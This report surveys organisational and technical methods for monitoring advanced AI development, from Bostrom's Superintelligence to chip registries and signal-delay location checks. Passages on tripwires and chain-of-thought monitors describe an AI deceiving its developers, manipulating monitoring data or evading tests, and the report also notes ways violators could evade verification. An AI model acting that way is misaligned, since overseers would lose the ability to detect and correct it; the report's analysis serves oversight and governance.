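# Organisational and technical methods of monitoring advanced AI development

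## What is being monitored, and what makes a method organisational or technical?

Monitoring AI development means finding out who is building advanced artificial intelligence, with what resources, and what their systems can do. Governments need to know this to enforce a law or trust a treaty partner. They cannot learn it from products on sale alone, because a developer can run a powerful system for its own purposes without announcing it. Organisational methods work through people and institutions, such as auditors who ask questions, employees who report breaches and intelligence services that recruit sources. Technical methods work through instruments and records, such as power meters, computation logs and tests of finished models. This report takes the two terms from a reader's comment on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, posted under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an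 instalment of an online reading group.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its time. Each model is a neural network, and networks of the same design differ in their weights, a very large set of numbers that fix how strongly a network's units act on one another. The weights are set by a training run, a computation that repeatedly adjusts them using data or trial and reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes development in stages, which overlap in practice, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

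Development starts with data. Staff and contractors collect text, images and audio, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. People do much of this work, so it leaves behind contracts, payroll records and workers who remember what they did. The dataset itself stays inside the company, and outsiders can see it only with the developer's permission.

Pre-training comes next and has the largest physical footprint of any stage. The developer feeds the data through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of owned or rented AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of calculation. The amount of calculation, or compute, is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's operations per second and by the running time. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil,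 Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach that total in about 29 days, and five thousand would take about 58 days. An inspector who counts only chips or only days can therefore misjudge the size of a run.

Wasil and colleagues list evidence of pre-training that a foreign government could examine without asking permission, including customs records, large payments for specialised hardware, power consumption and infrared images. During the run, the machines also produce logs, and the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate points. A government could learn far more about the purpose of the run from these internal records, but they are much harder to get.

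Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then shapes. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks and developers adjust its weights using a reward signal. People may supply the reward by rating answers, or a program may supply it where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code. Developers also train models to produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Post-training leaves behind training records, test results and chains of thought.

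Post-training matters more to a monitor than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Some of these techniques are nearly invisible from outside. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Satellite images and customs records would not reveal this. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it makes chip counts a poor guide to who has capable models.

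The developer then connects the model to filters, a chat interface, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets it plan and use tools. The company's own staff are often the first users. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before public release, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-5.5, and a company may keep a model in-house permanently. The in-house version can also differ from the one on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request, and may give internal systems write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. Evidence at this stage comes from usage records, access permissions and staff who work with the system every day, and the developer controls nearly all of it. *What Should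 Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of such use as limited and proposes that developers disclose their internal models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Once a model is released, the public can examine it directly, through an online interface or, if the developer publishes the weights, on their own machines. Developers keep updating systems after launch, so what is being monitored continues to change.

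### Four objects, three tasks

A monitor can look at four things: the people and projects, the chips and data centres, the training run, and the model's behaviour. It is hard to infer one from another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that determining how an owner uses a data centre is much harder than locating it. Similarly, if a model helps someone do harm, testing its answers will not show whether somebody trained its safeguards away or whether they were weak from the start. Determining that requires the training history. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the location of compute, the use of known compute for a large training run, and the authenticity of model evaluations as separate things to verify.

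The purposes of monitoring also differ. One is to track which projects are leading, how large they are, and roughly how far along they are. Estimates with wide margins of error are often enough for this purpose, which does not assume that anyone is cheating.

Checking that a known developer keeps its rules demands a stricter standard. It requires verification, which means evidence of whether a party keeps a rule or promise, in a form that others can trust. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two problems. The first is that a developer may make a false declaration, for instance by misreporting what it trained. Detecting this requires some independent trace of what the machines did. The second is that a developer may declare everything honestly and still break a rule, perhaps by deploying a model without a required approval and hoping that no one notices. Detecting this requires testing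 the declared model, data or code against the rule.

The remaining task is to find undeclared work. This task also has two versions, since the work may run on machines the monitor already knows about or on machines at a site it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues took their scheme's starting point from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the split is familiar from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise separates out the methods that can detect violations outside declared facilities.

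A method that works well for one of these tasks may be useless for another. A power meter in a declared data centre might expose calculations that the operator left out of its report, but it cannot detect activity at a second site in another country. An infrared image can identify a suspiciously hot building without the owner's consent, but it cannot establish whether the owner ran the safety tests it promised. Those tests cannot begin until someone provides the model. Whistleblower programmes are the closest to an exception. Baker and colleagues count them as applicable to every part of the problem, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those people are.

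This unevenness matters because violators can choose the least-watched route. As a hypothetical example, a scheme might catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres. A violator who knew this would build the hidden data centre, so the scheme's real detection rate would be about 20 percent. In general, the chance of detection is close to the lowest one among the available routes. Baker and colleagues note that this rule leaves out violators who spread small breaches over several routes, and that it assumes the least-watched route is not too expensive to take. The second assumption is questionable, because a secret site for thousands of chips costs far more than a false entry in a report.

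### Where the evidence comes from

A monitoring method is organisational if its evidence comes from people and institutions, as with declarations, interviews, audits, whistleblowers and intelligence work. It is technical if its evidence comes from instruments, computer records or tests, as with chip tracking, checks on training runs and model evaluations.

Other papers classify monitoring methods differently. Wasil and colleagues group ten methods by the cooperation each requires. Their "national technical means" are methods a state can use alone, so the category includes both whistleblowers and satellites. The term is narrower in arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* limits it to state-owned technologies that check compliance remotely, such as satellites and radar, so informants would not count. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) sorts by institutions,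 software and hardware, which puts third-party auditing under institutions but the audit trail, the record an auditor would want to read, under software. Baker and colleagues come closest to the division used here, separating "personnel-based" layers of verification from layers that rely on features inside AI chips or on devices attached to them.

Sorting methods by consent is better for a diplomat who wants to know what is possible without a treaty. Sorting them by evidence shows what a cheat must do to avoid being caught. The cheat must keep people quiet or get them to lie well to defeat an organisational method, while defeating a technical one means fooling an instrument, forging a record or moving the work out of range.

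### Three cases that do not sort neatly

Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of AI developers that combine interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews in one visit. The interviews provide organisational evidence and the training logs provide technical evidence. But the auditor usually gets the logs from the developer, and may have to trust whoever supplied them that they are complete and come from the run in question. Logs are more reliable when the auditor can check them against an independent measurement, such as the power the chips drew. The same concern about relying on the developer applies to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to staff, records and unreleased models.

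The evidence for a data centre's size may be largely technical, but the evidence for who uses it has to come from contracts, filings or people. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate size from satellite images. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A statistical model of cooling equipment converted this into a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. To get from power to chips, the researchers often also need to estimate which company owned which chips at the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". For a Chinese site, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses company disclosures as well as images.

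The hardest case is a model that reads another model's reasoning. OpenAI's reason for using one is that a person cannot practically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code from a superior programmer, but another model can screen a chain of thought for signs of cheating. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI applies such a monitor to its internal coding agents. The monitor receives the full conversation, including chains of thought and tool use, and passes only apparently problematic cases to human reviewers. OpenAI says less than 0.1 percent of traffic falls outside the monitor's coverage.

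For OpenAI's own staff this is technical evidence, since it comes from computer records. People outside the company have only its statement that the monitor exists, that it covers nearly everything and that people act on what it flags. A company's statement about itself is a declaration, which is the most ordinary kind of organisational evidence.

The distinction is therefore one of degree, and it applies better to each step in a chain of evidence than to a method as a whole. Baker and colleagues classify national intelligence under personnel, but note that it may involve intercepted signals and cyber operations as well as human sources. They also describe a range of roles for auditors, from receiving a single yes-or-no result from a machine to examining intermediate results at length. Even the most technical methods depend partly on people. A state that wanted to defeat a security feature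 inside a chip might need to alter the chip's design. A specialist with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many of the manufacturer's employees would by default know about such a change, and any of them could disclose it.

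## Why did Bostrom look to people and organisations?

Bostrom discusses monitoring in about two pages of chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where he considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world. By superintelligence he means a system that far exceeds human intelligence in virtually every area, and by takeoff he means the transition from roughly human level to that point. A government that wants to influence the outcome must notice the project before takeoff ends, and it may have little time. In one of Bostrom's examples, takeoff lasts a year, and the leading project starts six months before its closest rival. People do most of the work of improving the leader's system for the first nine months, and the system does most of it for the last three. When the leader finishes, the rival's system is still three months away from being able to take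 over its own improvement.

### From what states want to whom they would watch

Bostrom starts with governments' motives for monitoring. He expects them to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project through espionage, theft, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, and might destroy one it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, though he adds in a note that they might be looking hard without showing it. He thought they would probably start to watch groups and individuals who seemed to be doing relevant research once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be imminent.

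How hard this would be depends on what the government wants. If it only wants to keep track of the leader, watching the few best-resourced projects may be enough. If it wants to prevent all unauthorised work, it also has to find small teams and individuals, since many of them could make at least some progress. Larks, commenting on KatjaGrace's post, concluded from this that a government will find it easier to stay ahead of small teams with its own project than to ban everyone's work, and that this encourages an arms race.

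Bostrom's argument for looking to people rests mainly on the premise that AI research needs little equipment. He compares it with whole brain emulation, copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, which would need a lot of physical capital. In chapter 14 he lists scanning facilities, image-processing software and detailed neural modelling among the laborious steps that would give the world advance notice of emulation. AI research, he writes, "requires only a personal computer", and researchers could do some of the theory with pen and paper. The size of today's training runs puts that premise in doubt.

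Bostrom looked to people and organisations because he was unsure how big a successful AI project would be. He thought it might take a very large research programme or only a small group. He would not rule out a lone hacker, who might supply the last idea if researchers had already published most of the others. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. A spy could find the building sites and huge payroll of a project like that, but would find very little evidence of a few programmers working in an office.

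The programmers are easier to find. Bostrom thinks an agency could identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Such people have usually published papers, spoken at conferences, posted on internet forums or earned degrees from leading computer science departments. An agency could find others by mapping who communicates with whom. Bostrom later argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers have a reason to leave such traces, because publishing shows their skill to peers and future employers. The most capable young researchers probably have the most to gain from publishing, so companies that want to hire them have a reason to allow it. But a researcher who joins a secret programme will stop publishing, which leaves an agency with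 only their earlier papers and contacts.

Projects that were secret from the start would be harder to detect, because an ordinary software company could serve as a front. Bostrom thinks only careful analysis of the code would reveal what such a company was really trying to build. This takes so much highly skilled labour that an agency could examine only a few suspects this way. He adds in a note that a secret team could use encryption to work from scattered locations, leaving the physical act of typing as perhaps the only weak point. Reliable lie detection, if developed, would make the search much easier. Another note says a totalitarian state might round up scientists in the relevant fields and put them in work camps.

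Suppose, for example, that a country has 10,000 software companies, one of which is a front for a secret AI team, and that the agency has enough experts to read the code of 50 companies a year. If it picks companies at random, it has a 0.5 percent chance of reading the right code each year. If it first narrows the list to the 200 companies that employ known AI researchers or their close contacts, and the front is among them, the chance rises to 25 percent. Tracking people can therefore narrow the search enough to make the code review worthwhile, but it fails if the secret team consists of people nobody has heard of.

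### How agencies might still fail

Bostrom writes that a total intelligence failure is possible, particularly if the breakthrough comes before the public takes the issue seriously. Some breakthroughs are inherently hard to forecast, and he thinks this is a bigger problem for AI than for brain emulation, where steady progress would probably come first. Agencies may be too rigid to understand developments that are clear to some outsiders. Religious or political controversy could make the subject taboo for officials. Respected scientists might avoid it because of its association with hype, as happened in the two "AI winters", when the field fell out of favour. Industry groups might lobby to protect profitable businesses, and academics might unite against colleagues who raised concerns.

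Even a correct warning may be ignored. The physicist Leó Szilárd got Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter urging President Roosevelt to look into the atomic bomb. Roosevelt still doubted the project would work, even after it had reached full scale. Most of these failures are of judgement and politics, and better instruments would do little about them, because an accurate count of someone's computers will not persuade an official who thinks superintelligence is a subject for cranks.

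Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds Bostrom's whole account politically naive. He objects in particular to what he sees as an assumption that technology companies are not already tied to the national security infrastructure. Bostrom never states that assumption, but he writes as though agencies would start as outsiders who notice that certain people are doing interesting research. If Carrigan is right, an agency may already have contracts and contacts at the leading companies. This would make it easier to monitor whichever company was ahead, but it might also make the government less willing to restrain a company it depended on. Bostrom does not consider that possibility when he predicts prompt nationalisation.

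The charge of naivety is less fair to the passage as a whole, because Carrigan's quotation ends before the paragraphs on front companies, lobbying and bureaucratic failure, where Bostrom is quite pessimistic about governments. Carrigan also asserts the link between companies and the security services without giving examples, so it is unclear how much an agency would learn through it.

Bostrom expected coordination between states to be more likely if governments could effectively monitor every serious project, but he thought many countries could support a joint project even if they could not. With enough resources, the joint project would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if any rival had to stay small and secretive to avoid detection.

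This is hard to reconcile with what he says about the size of projects. If one person or a small group might have the decisive idea, money and staff give the joint project less of an advantage than he suggests. The argument is strongest if AI turns out to need large resources, and rivals would also be easiest to find in that case.

A joint project would also need monitoring, because its members might use its insights in covert national programmes. Larks points out that a country that cheats on a nuclear-sharing project still has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, while one that cheats on an AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. In chapter 14, Bostrom suggests that the scientists might have to live in physical isolation and communicate with the outside world only through one carefully vetted channel. In 2014 he thought the necessary security might be nearly unattainable,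 but that advances in lie detection and surveillance could make it feasible later this century. Apart from this, he says little in the chapter about how anyone would monitor a project.

### The reading-group criticism

KatjaGrace asked whether an AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. TRIZ-Ingenieur replied that it probably would not, because people would try very hard to switch off a threatening system in time. TRIZ-Ingenieur also accused Bostrom of discussing only organisational means of monitoring, not technical ones, and offered seven "technical options" for preventing such an advantage.

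| TRIZ-Ingenieur's option | What it would mainly do |
|---|---|
| Guard powerful inside knowledge through taboos, secrecy and action against organised internet crime | Keep useful information from an AI |
| Keep life-supporting infrastructure independent of the internet | Limit what an AI could control |
| Use strong cryptography to resist cyberattacks | Stop an AI from seizing more computers |
| Ban backdoors in all systems | Remove security weaknesses |
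| Make AI development transparent and monitor cyberattacks | Produce evidence about projects and attacks |
| Build weaker AI that specialises in monitoring other AIs | Produce evidence about an AI's conduct |
| Give AI a fixed "social conscience" | Shape an AI's goals |

Only two of the seven items on the technical list are monitoring methods. The other five are meant to make an AI less dangerous, whether or not anyone is watching it. A hospital that disconnects its equipment from the internet is harder to attack, but it learns nothing about who is building which AI systems. Transparency is also an odd item for a technical list, since a company can be transparent by answering questions truthfully.

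The clearest technical method proposed is to have AIs monitor other AIs. In another comment, TRIZ-Ingenieur quotes a 2007 talk by the researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that humans probably could not monitor systems that think faster than they do, but that AIs could monitor one another. His scheme also needed a constitution that both people and AIs would follow, and he wanted economists, psychologists and sociologists to help design it.

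TRIZ-Ingenieur's own story about catching a secret project relies almost entirely on organisational methods. A hedge fund secretly develops a self-improving AI to trade on the markets. Other traders notice its unusual success, and an insider-trading investigation soon exposes the fund, without anyone needing to inspect a chip or test a model. The story depends on the project having to make conspicuous profits before it is ready for anything worse, which a project with a patient sponsor could avoid.

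Bostrom's passage includes some technical monitoring, so it is too strong to say that he looked only to people and organisations. Code analysis takes its evidence from computer records, although people read them, and lie detection takes its evidence from an instrument, although it is used on a person. But neither technique would find a project that nobody yet suspected, because experts need access to the code and an interrogator needs someone to question. The passage mentions nothing that would detect AI work from a distance, such as satellite images of buildings or records of chip sales. It would be right to say, more narrowly, that Bostrom gives governments no technical means of searching for unknown projects.

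### Tripwires

Bostrom says much more about technical monitoring in chapter 9, where he discusses the AI itself. He defines a tripwire as a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts the AI down if the tests show signs of dangerous activity. The programmers can then study the recordings and decide whether to change the system, restart it or abandon the project.

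Some tripwires respond to behaviour. Detectors around a confined system could pick up attempts to send radio signals or use off-limits computing resources. The programmers could also set a trap, such as a socket that looks like an internet connection but shuts the system down if the AI tries to use it. Other tripwires respond to ability. Automated tests would frequently measure the AI's skills, and the programmers could slow or pause the AI if it improved unexpectedly fast or came near a dangerous level of competence. Modern tests of models are similar.

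The most ambitious tripwires would respond to what happens inside the system. An unexpected change in how the AI represented its final goals might trigger a shutdown and a review. If programmers could read its beliefs and plans, they might detect when it first formed an intention to deceive them. Bostrom warns that such inspection may be impossible for some designs. Certain neural networks store information in ways that do not match human concepts, and he suggests this may be a reason to avoid them, although frontier developers still chose neural networks.

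Bostrom did not expect tripwires to contain a full superintelligence, which might find ways around any test people could devise. He saw them mainly as a temporary safeguard during development. An AI might also manipulate the evidence. Bostrom lists power consumption, processor use and memory use among the ways information can leak out of a sealed-off system. A monitor could use all of these as data, but an AI that expected someone to read this data could change its behaviour to influence the reader.

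Even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers simply switch the system back on after a warning, or make a token change to stop the same alarm going off again. The alarm also goes to the people running the project, so a government would hear about it only if the project had to report it or someone inside chose to. Bostrom describes technical monitoring for developers who want to know what their own AI is doing and organisational monitoring for governments that want to know what developers are doing, but he does not connect the two.

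### A reconstruction of his reasons

Bostrom never says why he relies so heavily on people when he discusses monitoring by governments, so any explanation is a reconstruction. The text best supports an explanation based on the personal-computer premise. If AI researchers use the same machines as everyone else, governments have to identify them by their skills and contacts rather than their equipment. The order of the passage fits this reading, since Bostrom introduces the researchers' visible trails as a partial answer to the lack of distinctive equipment. His comparison with brain emulation also suggests that he had no objection to physical evidence where he expected to find some.

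The book's general level of detail may also be part of the reason. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, praised its analysis of AI safety but found the final chapters on strategy "fairly abstract", with few concrete suggestions for acting on the concerns raised earlier. He did not comment on the monitoring passage, which comes much earlier in the book. Still, if the strategy chapters offer few practical proposals, it is less surprising that two pages on monitoring do not describe a system for tracking hardware.

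TRIZ-Ingenieur suggests, less charitably, that Bostrom did not want to spoil a simple story in which an AI improves itself very rapidly and disaster follows. The comment gives no evidence for this motive, and the book contains some evidence against it. Bostrom describes automatic shutdown mechanisms and argues that governments could probably identify most of the relevant researchers, which a writer protecting that story would have little reason to do.

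Another participant in the same discussion, SteveG, did consider hardware as a means of control. SteveG suggested that an international agreement might restrict advanced AI to a limited amount of hardware for a while, if future theoretical work showed that to be the right course. SteveG and Bostrom differed mainly over how much hardware a dangerous project would need.

More recent plans include monitoring hardware as well as people. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers, alongside a global system for monitoring compute. That system would ideally exempt ordinary consumer computers, but the exemption might have to end if sufficiently advanced models had already spread, or if better algorithms had made dangerous work possible with very little compute. A government would then face something close to the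 problem Bostrom described in 2014, because suspicious work could be done on almost any machine.

### Who should receive the information?

Bostrom also saw a danger in revealing too much. In chapter 14 he describes a simple model of a race between AI teams. Each team has a certain capability and decides how many safety precautions to take. Its performance is roughly its capability minus the slowdown from those precautions. The team with the highest performance builds the first superintelligence, and the fewer precautions it took, the more dangerous the result.

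Suppose two teams each have a capability of 10. One spends 3 on safety and scores 7, so the other can win by spending 2 and scoring 8. The first team then has a reason to cut its spending to 1, and this continues until neither spends anything. If the capabilities are 10 and 4 instead, the leader can spend 5 on safety and still win with a score of 5, even if its rival spends nothing. Large gaps in capability therefore make the race safer.

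Knowing the gaps in capability between teams could make an AI race safer or more dangerous. A leader who knows it is far ahead has room to be careful, while teams that know they are level have a reason to take extra risks. Bostrom reports that in these models the information increases the danger on average. The race is least dangerous when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and most dangerous when every team knows every team's capability. If the models are right, a monitor that published accurate rankings of AI projects could make the race more dangerous.

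Two of the model's assumptions limit this result. The first is that the teams have made no deal, yet checking that everyone keeps a deal is one of the main reasons to monitor. A treaty that required minimum safety spending would stop teams from cutting safety, provided that inspectors could tell whether each team complied. The second is that any information a team gains is about relative capability, but an inspector could report that a company had broken a safety rule without revealing how strong its models were.

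In a 2017 paper, Bostrom wrote that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations. He was more worried about openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities. Sharing these could make the competition so close around the time advanced AI arrives that no developer could win while using a safety method that delayed its work or limited performance. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders could contribute to a project's safety work and supervise the organisation's plans and goals.

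To illustrate how far openness could go, Bostrom imagines a laboratory with always-on webcams and microphones that let outsiders listen to research conversations and management meetings. He does not recommend this. Although the method is technical, it would mostly record people discussing their plans, which an interviewer would also want to hear about. It would reveal research ideas too. A supervisor bound by confidentiality could attend the same meetings, read the company's code and tell a regulator only whether the company had kept its commitments, which would give rivals much less to copy.

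## Can chips and data centres be found and tracked?

Bostrom focused on monitoring people largely because he thought AI research needed only a personal computer. That is still true of theory and small experiments, but no longer of frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 (released in 2025). A good gaming computer that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4.

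Suppose an AI chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. Over 90 days it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 161,000 chips. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws about 225 megawatts, slightly more than the capacity Epoch AI estimated for Google's building in Omaha. A 90-day run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6,400 chips and 9 megawatts.

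### How quickly the footprint shrinks

These numbers fall as researchers find more efficient ways to train. In the same illustration, suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a developer could match the smaller run with about 240 chips, or with about 30 if the compute needed falls sixfold each year.

| Illustrative 90-day run | Chips | Power |
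|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 161,000 | 225 MW |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,400 | 9 MW |
| Same capability as the 2 × 10²⁵ run, three years later, at 3x a year | 240 | 0.3 MW |
| Same capability as the 2 × 10²⁵ run, three years later, at 6x a year | 30 | 0.04 MW |

Published estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a fall of 2.8x a year. The 95 percent confidence interval was five to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Over three years, that interval alone means the smaller run could need anywhere from about 45 to about 1,100 chips.

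In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) question whether algorithms improve at a single rate. The earlier work implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but their small-scale experiments and reading of the literature could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold. They attribute most of the difference to one change in network design, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, a secret project with few chips has gained less from better algorithms than the earlier estimate implies. Both papers are about pre-training, though, and a project that can distil a stronger model may need much less compute than either implies.

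Frontier developers have mostly used efficiency gains to attempt bigger training runs, so the leading projects remain conspicuous, but the same gains make older capabilities easier to hide. Physical evidence is therefore most useful for tracking which projects are ahead and roughly how large they are. It can also help find undeclared work that uses thousands of chips, although more efficient methods and training spread over many sites make such work harder to detect. It is least useful for checking whether a known developer follows its rules. Inspectors can use it to enforce limits on the number or location of chips, but they need records of what the chips computed to enforce most other rules.

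### The argument for following chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose that monitors focus on chips and their supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. They think a covert data centre may be hard to find. They also expect distributed training to let many data centres act as one, so an inspector who finds one may have found only a small part of the project. Chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate. Their supply chain is also narrow, so a monitor can start with a few companies instead of searching whole countries.

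In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, monitors first locate the chips by counting them at the factory or by using inspections to check owners' declarations. They then monitor the chips with security cameras in the data centres or a mechanism on the chip that proves its location. Inspectors could start using the low-tech methods immediately if governments let them in, but the on-chip mechanism needs better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

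I find no reason in their argument to doubt the order of priority, but it is stronger for some chips than others.

Tracking chips works best when it starts at a factory the monitor can watch. Many chips were sold before any registry began, and a monitor has to rely on their owners to declare them. Chips from a country outside the agreement are even harder to track. Huawei, for example, designs AI chips in China, and a record of Nvidia's exports would not include them.

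### Registries and trade records

A chip registry might record each chip's serial number, buyer and installation site, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The manufacturer would register each chip when it left the factory, sellers would record transfers, and inspectors would visit sites to check serial numbers against the registry.

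Inspectors would probably check a sample of the declared chips, which is more likely to expose a large diversion than a small one. If an owner has declared 6,400 chips and 5 percent are missing, an inspector who picks 60 at random from the declaration has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.5 percent are missing, the chance drops to about 26 percent.

Small errors in a chip registry matter more as training becomes more efficient. If a registry listed 10 million chips, the 161,000 needed for the larger run would be 1.6 percent of the total, so even a fairly sloppy registry might show that they were missing. The 6,400 needed for the smaller run would be 0.064 percent. If training efficiency triples every year, the smaller run would need only 0.0024 percent of the chips after three years, and ordinary clerical mistakes and broken chips could easily hide a loss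 of that size.

Such a registry is still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a version that would store serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter unnoticed. Customs records already exist, but they count categories of goods rather than individual chips. The same paper describes work by Ramli that uses customs records to look for countries acting as intermediaries, partly by testing whether changes in one trade flow help predict later changes in another. A positive result gives investigators a route to examine but does not prove smuggling.

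Estimates of smuggling show how much these records can miss. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. If all of them were as fast as the chip in the example, they would be nearly enough for the larger run, although nothing suggests that one project has them all. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia processors moving along regional trade routes. That is roughly 300 chips at the prices implied by the first estimate, so either the estimate is much too high or investigators can trace only a small fraction of the trade.

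C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US and Singaporean authorities have investigated for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Purchase records can't show whether chips were diverted, because the records are the same whether the chips stayed in the declared data centre or left a month later.

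Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. An earlier indictment, in November 2025, alleged a smuggling route through Thailand and Malaysia.

### Timing a chip's reply

A chip could report its own position by GPS, but IAPS notes that researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes GPS signals, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS prefers a method based on signal delay, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

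A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so that the server can tell which chip answered. The server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away for each millisecond of one-way delay. Measurements from several landmarks each give a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

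Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore. If a landmark there gets a reply from the chip within 2 milliseconds, the one-way delay is at most 1 millisecond and the chip is within about 200 kilometres, so it cannot be in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China, but it may still be in Singapore on a slow connection. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply shows that a chip is nearby but a slow one does not show that it is far away.

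Honest owners may fail the test because internet traffic takes indirect routes. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500. A regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, to set a limit that no cheat can beat. But this makes every circle of possible locations 50% wider, and based on some trials with real delays, IAPS suspects that more than half of the checks might then fail to confirm a true location. If regulators treated every failure as a warning, they would get many false alarms.

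Sources disagree about how precisely chips can be located. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error below 10 kilometres where landmarks are very well placed, but gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres for the method overall. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports tracking, puts the median error at about 60 miles (97 kilometres). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best case of 20 miles (32 kilometres) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 167 landmarks placed one older Nvidia chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site, and a newer chip was placed within 44 kilometres.

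Any of these levels of accuracy would usually be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but they may not be enough near a border. Gdansk in Poland, for example, is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Even an accuracy of 20 miles is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

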